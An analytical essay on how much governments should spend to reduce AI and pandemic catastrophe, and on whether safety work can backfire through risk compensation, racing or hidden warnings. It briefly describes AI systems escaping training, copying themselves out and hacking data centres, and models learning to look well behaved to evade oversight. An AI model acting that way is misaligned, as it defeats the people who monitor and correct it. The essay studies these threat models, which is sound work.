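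The package is also mostly about pandemics. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion itemised, and the case for the pandemic measures is much firmer because it doesn't depend on guessing the odds of an unprecedented event. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 has occurred about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

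There is no such record for AI. Still, a sceptic who rejects the $10 billion has to be confident that it would achieve almost nothing, since cutting the risk by 2 in a million would be enough to justify it. A stronger objection is that the money might do harm. Training on human ratings, for instance, began partly as safety research but may have sped up the AI race. If a programme could raise the risk as easily as lower it, the low threshold doesn't show that the money is worth spending.

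### How much should a selfish country spend?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much a country should spend to reduce AI's existential risk if its people care only about themselves. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, he points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

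In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the spending lowers the chance that it does. The person should keep spending until the last dollar buys as much through added safety as it would through consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, this happens when

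*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by a year's consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones uses cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1 per cent for *δ* and 180 for *V* (a $10 million life divided by $56,000 of consumption). The right-hand side is then 1.8 per cent.

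The fuller version of the model lets these quantities change as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk starts at 1 per cent, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5 per cent. Spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 per cent.

| Assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year, as published |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% |
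| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly those in which the risk was small or hard to reduce.

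These shares look too high on Jones's own figures. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 each. In return, each person's risk of dying falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth only about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this version of the paper, from March 2025. The model counts ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of lost consumption.

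If people pay for all ten years, the best share of GDP to spend is zero in the baseline and in most of the simulations. With a starting risk of 5 per cent, the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, it is about 8 per cent a year. The cautious calculation still supports some spending, but its 1.8 per cent falls to 0.18 per cent of GDP a year, or roughly $50 billion.

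The cautious calculation gives a positive answer where the baseline gives zero because the baseline assumes that even the first dollars reduce the risk very little, with $300 billion lowering it by less than 0.004 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect each dollar to reduce risk about twenty times as much, though across three kinds of risk. They think governments have done so little that cheap and effective measures remain. This is plausible, but neither they nor Jones can test it.

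*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a more dramatic figure, finding that even with a risk of about 1 per cent, a government acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. But that figure is for a guaranteed good outcome, which no one is offering. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth far less.

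### Will richer societies buy more safety?

People might buy enough protection later even if they don't now, because they will be richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society whose technology keeps improving and whose government decides how much consumption to give up for safety. In their main illustration the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is

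0.00012 × *A* × *x*²,

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. If technology doubles and nobody gives anything up, the risk doubles. If people put the whole gain into safety, *x* falls to a half, they consume as much as before, and the risk halves.

In this model, people in a poor society give up no consumption for safety because they badly need what they consume. As they get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Eventually they start paying for safety, and the risk falls from then on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with a pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In their illustration, which starts in 1949, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today and begins to fall around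 2049, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe for good.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore argue that if dangerous technologies already exist, a society that stops growing remains exposed to them forever, while one that grows can get through the dangerous period sooner. They estimate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. They kept the main conclusion in a December 2025 revision, in which the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

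The good outcome requires, among other things, that an extra dollar be worth less than half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Otherwise people never become willing to pay enough for safety. Most economists' estimates satisfy this condition. Safety measures must also be able to outpace the danger when society puts all its new wealth into them.

Governments also have to respond. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, regardless of technological change. In that case, faster growth reduces the chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero. This example resembles the AI Act's five-year process more closely than their main model does.

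The case for speed is also weaker if the danger comes from developing a technology instead of having it. Running ten risky experiments in one year may be no safer than running them over ten years, and it is more dangerous if the experiments make one another riskier or the pace leaves no time to learn from them. Much of the risk from AI comes from development, since a single training run could produce a system that escapes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous in such cases.

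Wealth may not make countries careful if they fear one another. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, a commenter argued that the fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Wealth also grows slowly. At the 2 per cent growth in the illustration, people are only 22 per cent richer after ten years, which is all the time Jones allows before the danger arrives. AI could speed up growth, but then the wealth and the danger would arrive at the same time.

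### Why governments spend so little

If protection is such good value, it is odd that voters don't demand it. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a notice of a lecture by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, outlines his explanation. In the familiar tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource such as a fishery each take too much, but they can watch the catch shrink and learn to set limits. Wiener's "tragedy of the uncommons" concerns disasters so rare that people have no such experience to learn from. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example, and they have no example of human extinction to remember. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so a billion deaths don't feel a thousand times worse than a million.

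Bad memory can't be the whole explanation, because governments neglected pandemics even after Covid-19. Shulman and Thornley note that an American spending bill originally included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but Congress cut the money before passing the bill as the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. They calculate that spending $32 billion a year could have been worthwhile.

Politicians have little to gain from prevention. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people at about 0.7 per cent in a four-year term. A president who ignored the risk would therefore have a better than 99 per cent chance of leaving office before one happened. A president who spent billions and succeeded would have nothing to show voters, who can't see a catastrophe that didn't occur. Many Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI, but that doesn't mean they would vote out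 a politician over a research budget. Executive orders have long required American agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, but Congress doesn't have to fund a programme just because it would pass the same test.

Campaigning for a safer world is also not in the campaigner's own interest, because they bear much of the burden and get only one person's share of the safety. Shulman and Thornley expect longtermists to do much of the campaigning. So a policy may need advocates who also care about future generations, even if the interests of present citizens would fully justify it.

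Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if a programme reduced everyone's risk equally, about 96 per cent of the lives it saved would be abroad. The United States is large enough for many programmes to pass the test anyway. But if a country of 5 million people cut the world's risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 5,000 of its own citizens on average, a benefit worth $71 billion at the American figure. A programme that did this for $100 billion would fail the test, even though it would be worth trillions to the world. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost of such programmes, though each would be tempted to let the others pay.

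Nobody publishes a reliable total for current spending on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, but they rely on an estimate for 2020. Britain alone gave its national AI safety body £100 million at its launch in 2023. Companies don't report safety spending separately, and it is hard to decide what to count. If the 100 or more employees whom Anthropic moved to safety work in November cost $1 million a year each, that move alone costs at least $100 million a year. OpenAI's new monitoring of its training runs could cost more.

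Total spending may therefore have passed the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley had in mind for AI, although companies spend much of their share on making their own products work as intended. But even $10 billion a year, a hundred times the old figure, would be about 0.03 per cent of American GDP, a fifth of the $50 billion that Jones's cautious calculation supports, and a small fraction of what Anthropic alone has committed to computing.

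### What changes if future people count?

A cost-benefit analysis that counts only people now alive treats extinction, which would kill all 8 billion of them, as 1.6 times as bad as a disaster that kills 5 billion. For someone who also cares about future generations, the difference is much larger, because only extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

Shulman and Thornley nevertheless argue that governments should stick to the present-focused test. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, even a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice. A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it.

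They also think the stricter policy would add little safety, because the best measures against extinction already pass the ordinary test and each further measure has less risk left to reduce. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys humanity's prospects, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Suppose also that safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once a government has adopted one, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

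Someone who cares mainly about the far future would have some different priorities. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1 per cent. They would therefore move money from reducing nuclear risk to reducing the risks from AI and engineered diseases. They would also build refuges from which a few survivors could restart civilisation, which do almost nothing for most people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. At $5 a year from each American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

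Two gaps are harder to close this way. The value of a statistical life measures only deaths, so an analyst who relied on it would give no weight to a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody. Officials could ask people what they would pay to avoid one, but most of its victims could not be asked because they have not been born yet. Discounting also reduces the weight given to distant dangers. At 3 per cent a year, a life saved in 60 years counts for about a sixth of a life saved today, and at 7 per cent for less than a fiftieth.

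Whose interests count matters most when safety requires delay. Jones found in earlier work that people who care only about themselves may accept quite large risks from AI if it would also help them live longer. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by almost 0.4 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of it. Someone who also counted future generations would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction. People with these two views could agree on a budget for alignment research and safer laboratories but disagree about a pause.

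## Can fixing today's problems make a catastrophe more likely?

Several people who take existential risk seriously have argued that some AI safety work makes people less safe by letting AI grow more powerful, hiding its faults or bringing in money for the AI race. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who calls AI safety "a great cause to work in" but accepts that his own overall impact may be negative.

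### Does safety make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because it would help her climb higher before she falls, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

They think AI safety may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

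1. AI will eventually fail, where a failure is an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. If we adopt safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument still holds if we are slightly less certain of the first premise. Suppose that without a safety measure AI fails early and kills 100,000 people, while with it AI fails later and kills 10 million. Even if the measure had a 50 per cent chance of preventing the later failure, it would raise the expected number of deaths from 100,000 to 5 million. The measure would be worth adopting only if it reduced the chance of the later failure to below 1 per cent.

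Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One, from optimists, is that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait gives AI more time to gain power. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up, since it depends on fallible people and equipment, and preventing every failure takes great precision that causing damage doesn't require. AI could also help with safety, but if its abilities to protect and to harm were evenly matched, its ability to harm would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the more damage it would do.

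Other measures would limit the damage from a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release, but they expect damage to be even harder to undo than to prevent. They acknowledge that some measures do both, like handles fixed to the rock that help the climber go up and that she can also grab if she falls. Such handles might be a good idea even if they led her to climb higher.

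The third group, the "holists", look beyond the first failure. They hope people will learn more from a serious accident than from a mild one, or that AI's benefits will outweigh even a terrible end. Or they think disaster is coming anyway, so people may as well save lives in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues answer that people would have to apply any lessons through the same fallible institutions, and that the benefits are speculative. They add that AI that seemed safe might attract more funding and bring the final disaster sooner.

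But a climber who has a small fall must start again from the ground, whereas AI developers keep their chips, methods and trained models after an early failure. OpenAI, for example, resumed its work in stages after the attack on Hugging Face. If developers in the example carry on after the early failure and the later one happens anyway, refusing the safety measure lets 100,000 people die and saves nobody. Cappelen and colleagues reply to a similar point that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb, but this assumes that each climb starts from the ground. Their argument works only if an early failure stops developers, or at least makes them much more careful.

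Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety* raised two more objections. One was that developers are rushing ahead without any promising alignment method, which suggests that they would develop more powerful AI even without safety measures. The other was that the argument overlooks the measure Yudkowsky and others most want, which is to stop that development.

### Does preventing incidents silence the alarm?

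A forum post written after the attack on Hugging Face makes a related argument about incidents that safety work prevents. It describes two equilibria, or levels to which safety effort tends to return after a disturbance.

One equilibrium is the amount a company spends on safety. Safety work protects its brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company keeps spending more on it until the next dollar would earn at least as much if spent on making its models more capable. If outsiders do some of the safety work for free, the company has less reason to do it.

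The other is in awareness of risk among companies, governments and the public, and it works like a thermostat. Incidents alarm people into putting more effort into safety, and when that makes incidents rarer, people relax again. If society tolerates about ten alarming incidents a year and a charity pays for a tool that prevents four, companies and regulators may let their own efforts slip until there are ten again. People also respond only to the danger they can see, so if AI systems learned to look well behaved, people would settle for far too little safety.

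The post's author hopes that large warning signs will lead to a treaty before AI systems can take over the world. On that view, work that prevents visible incidents could be slightly harmful. The harm would be slight because, if nobody did the work, smaller incidents would probably happen sooner and prompt somebody to do it.

How much harm an incident does depends on what AI can do at the time. The author describes an early phase in which AI systems couldn't take over even if unrestrained, so developers can learn from their misbehaviour with comparatively little harm. Later, the systems could take over unless developers had good controls, and later still no controls would be enough. Ideally, companies would leave the controls off during the early phase and have them working as soon as it ended, but the author isn't sure when they should start.

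That uncertainty is a good reason to start early. A company could lose everything by installing its controls a year too late, which is worse than losing some warnings by installing them a year too soon. The thermostat is also unreliable, as the author admits, because governments may respond late, too weakly or too strongly. Giving up a working safeguard to preserve warnings that people might ignore would be a mistake.

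The author makes exceptions for work that has little effect on visible incidents, such as lobbying for laws on existential risk, finding ways to verify a treaty, and ambitious alignment research that would be useful only for much more powerful systems.

### Does outside money replace company money?

Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on monitoring its models next year, and a foundation pays for a free tool that does $20 million of that work. If the company cuts its monitoring budget to $80 million and spends the difference on larger models, the foundation has bought no extra monitoring and has in effect paid for faster AI. If the company puts half of the savings into other safety work, the foundation has bought $10 million of extra safety work for its $20 million. Similarly, a talented researcher who joins a company's safety team because of the cause may accept a lower salary than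 somebody equally good would have demanded, and the company can spend the difference on larger models.

It is hard to help a careful developer without also helping it race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a government that can make computing cheaper for particular developers. In the model, subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful. The model covers cheaper computing, not grants for safety research, but a company can spend the money it saves from either subsidy in the same way.

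The forum post argues that displacement hasn't done much damage so far. Until recently, companies had little commercial reason to pay for work relevant to existential risk, so outsiders mostly funded work that companies would not have paid for. The attack on Hugging Face may have given companies more reason to pay, which makes displacement a bigger concern for future grants. Still, displacement frees little money for companies. At Anthropic's recent rate, $20 million is less than three hours' revenue. People who care about extinction may also do the same job differently, for example by refusing to cover up a fault just because the model now passes the test.

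Some critics worry more about reputations than budgets. They argue that safety teams make a company look safer without making it much safer, which weakens support for restricting it. A careers organisation disagreed in its reply to *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post about jobs at leading AI companies. The organisation thinks working at such a company, even outside safety, can be the best step for some people.

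### Did making chatbots useful speed up the race?

Successful alignment research might also raise the risk. Training on human ratings made chatbots useful enough to sell. Sales attract investors, whose money pays for larger models and draws in more competitors. Dangerous capabilities then arrive sooner, leaving researchers less time to make them safe. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. *Notes on risk compensation* adds that companies may feel comfortable releasing more capable models because training on human ratings has made them more reliable.

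Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends it. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems, such as a model that misleads its raters, until they have built the basic method and watched it fail. He also thinks that others would have developed it once it became profitable, and that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. He prefers early, gradual progress because he expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study. His "wild guess" is that his work brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

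In early 2023 a critic replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as $10 billion of investment, and that human ratings were almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano thought the free, simple chat window mattered more, and that training on well-written sample conversations would have worked about as well.

They then found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. The critic was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and so was claiming that ChatGPT had increased investment by 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano readily accepted this. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

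Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided a rough test that February of whether training with human ratings was essential to a successful product. One observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without such ratings, and called it economically unviable because it behaved so badly. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, so the episode didn't settle the question.

A few weeks may matter less than the number of companies in the race. The critic feared that regulation would be much harder once Google and Microsoft were both competing hard. Someone else answered that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that startling products make the public more willing to support regulation. ChatGPT's popularity helped to strengthen Europe's AI Act, which partly supports that answer. Christiano's case is fairly convincing for his own early work, because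 others had strong reasons to develop the method, but it doesn't justify everything that researchers call alignment. He says that improving the method isn't automatically good, and he wants more research on rare, high-stakes failures and on answers that people can't easily judge.

### Do people take more risks when they are better protected?

Economists have studied a similar problem in road safety for fifty years. It is called risk compensation, and it occurs when people respond to protection by behaving more dangerously. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had taken enough extra risks to cancel out the benefits of federal car-safety standards. However, *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on preventing HIV, reports that later research showed his results were wrong.

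If wearing a seat belt made drivers more reckless, seat-belt laws should increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) looked for this effect in American data from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 per cent. Deaths among people outside vehicles showed no consistent increase, though they did rise in a few of the alternative calculations.

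The best evidence that people fully compensate for safety improvements by taking more risk comes from *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006). It found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, even though safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have them. Drivers seemed to use the extra safety to get places faster.

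*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched the records of 2.6 million Israeli cars with a year of speeding tickets. Its estimates imply that car models with electronic warning systems received roughly 11 to 14 per cent more speeding tickets than similar models without them. But the effect appeared only among drivers prone to other violations, whom the researchers identified by their parking tickets. The paper also cites a simulation in which driver-assistance systems achieved little more than half of their ideal benefit but still prevented 13 to 30 per cent of crashes.

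Studies outside driving have found little or only partial risk compensation. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* describes an analysis in which adjusting for risk compensation barely changed the estimated benefit of helmets. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people stood closer to someone wearing a face mask, but *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* concludes that this was at most partial compensation.

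A safeguard makes things worse only if people respond by taking enough extra risk to outweigh the safety it added, and these studies seldom find that. Suppose a new safeguard halves the chance of an accident each time a company releases a model, and the company responds by releasing 50 per cent more models. The expected number of accidents still falls by a quarter. But if the company also builds more powerful models, and each accident does three times as much damage, the expected damage more than doubles. The road studies are least reassuring about this second response, which matters most, because drivers can use safer cars to go faster but can't turn them into something that could kill millions.

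AI developers may also compensate more than drivers do. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, who found that compensation depends on whether people notice a safety measure, what effect they think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. A driver may never think about the airbag, but an AI developer designs its own safeguards, measures how well they work, gains by moving faster and decides what to build next.

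Evidence from an experiment on racing is more mixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, safe work moved a player forward one step and unsafe work one and a half. Unsafe work also brought a higher immediate payoff, but each unsafe round raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

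Players who faced a maximum risk of 60 per cent were no more reckless than those who faced 90 per cent, which counts against simple risk compensation. The rival's behaviour mattered more. When two players were level, a player who had just worked safely had almost twice the odds of switching to unsafe work if the rival had just worked unsafely. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis, so they need confirming, and only the players were at risk. The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent also differed more from the other two groups than those two did from each other, so a very large improvement in safety might still tempt people to be reckless.

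In theory, a competitor that falls behind may still be cautious. In the model of rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided that the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. Reducing hostility between competitors could therefore help them keep the benefits of safety research. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a tool for exploring trade-offs between safety and performance, similarly warns that technical research alone may not be enough.

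### Which safety work do these arguments leave alone?

Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterile surgical instruments, aircraft checklists and door locks from their argument, because a sterile scalpel, for example, doesn't gradually become more dangerous. Some work on AI is equally hard to fault.

| Type of work | Could it let AI grow more powerful before it fails? | Could it hide warning signs? | Would companies pay for it anyway? |
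|---|---|---|---|
| Training chatbots to do what users want | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring and containing models | Yes | Yes, if the company keeps quiet about what it catches | Partly |
| Publishing tests that reveal dangerous behaviour | Possibly, if developers fix only what the tests find | No, it creates them | Rarely |
| Screening DNA orders and securing hospitals' computers | Only if it makes people less cautious about AI | Partly, by preventing attacks | Rarely |
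| Developing ways to verify a treaty | No, if the treaty limits AI's power | No | Rarely |

Even the kinds of work most likely to backfire may do more good than harm. Monitoring, for instance, could let a company build a more powerful model, but it could also catch that model trying to escape.

None of these arguments justifies causing accidents. Cappelen and colleagues present theirs as a puzzle, though they find it disturbingly hard to answer. They suggest that if it is right, governments might ban some AI research, restrict hardware or redirect safety work. Someone who knows that AI development will end in catastrophe should try to stop it, not just withhold the safety fixes that help it continue.

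The forum post comes closer to wanting accidents, saying that more warning signs "would be great". One example is an incident in which AI agents copy themselves out of a company and hack data centres before people contain them. But the post favours getting these warnings with as little loss of safety as possible, and describes good controls as essential once AI systems could take over without them. Nobody could let such an incident happen and be sure of containing it. A developer that stops an escape and publishes what happened can raise much of the same alarm without anyone being harmed, which is a reason to make companies report near misses.
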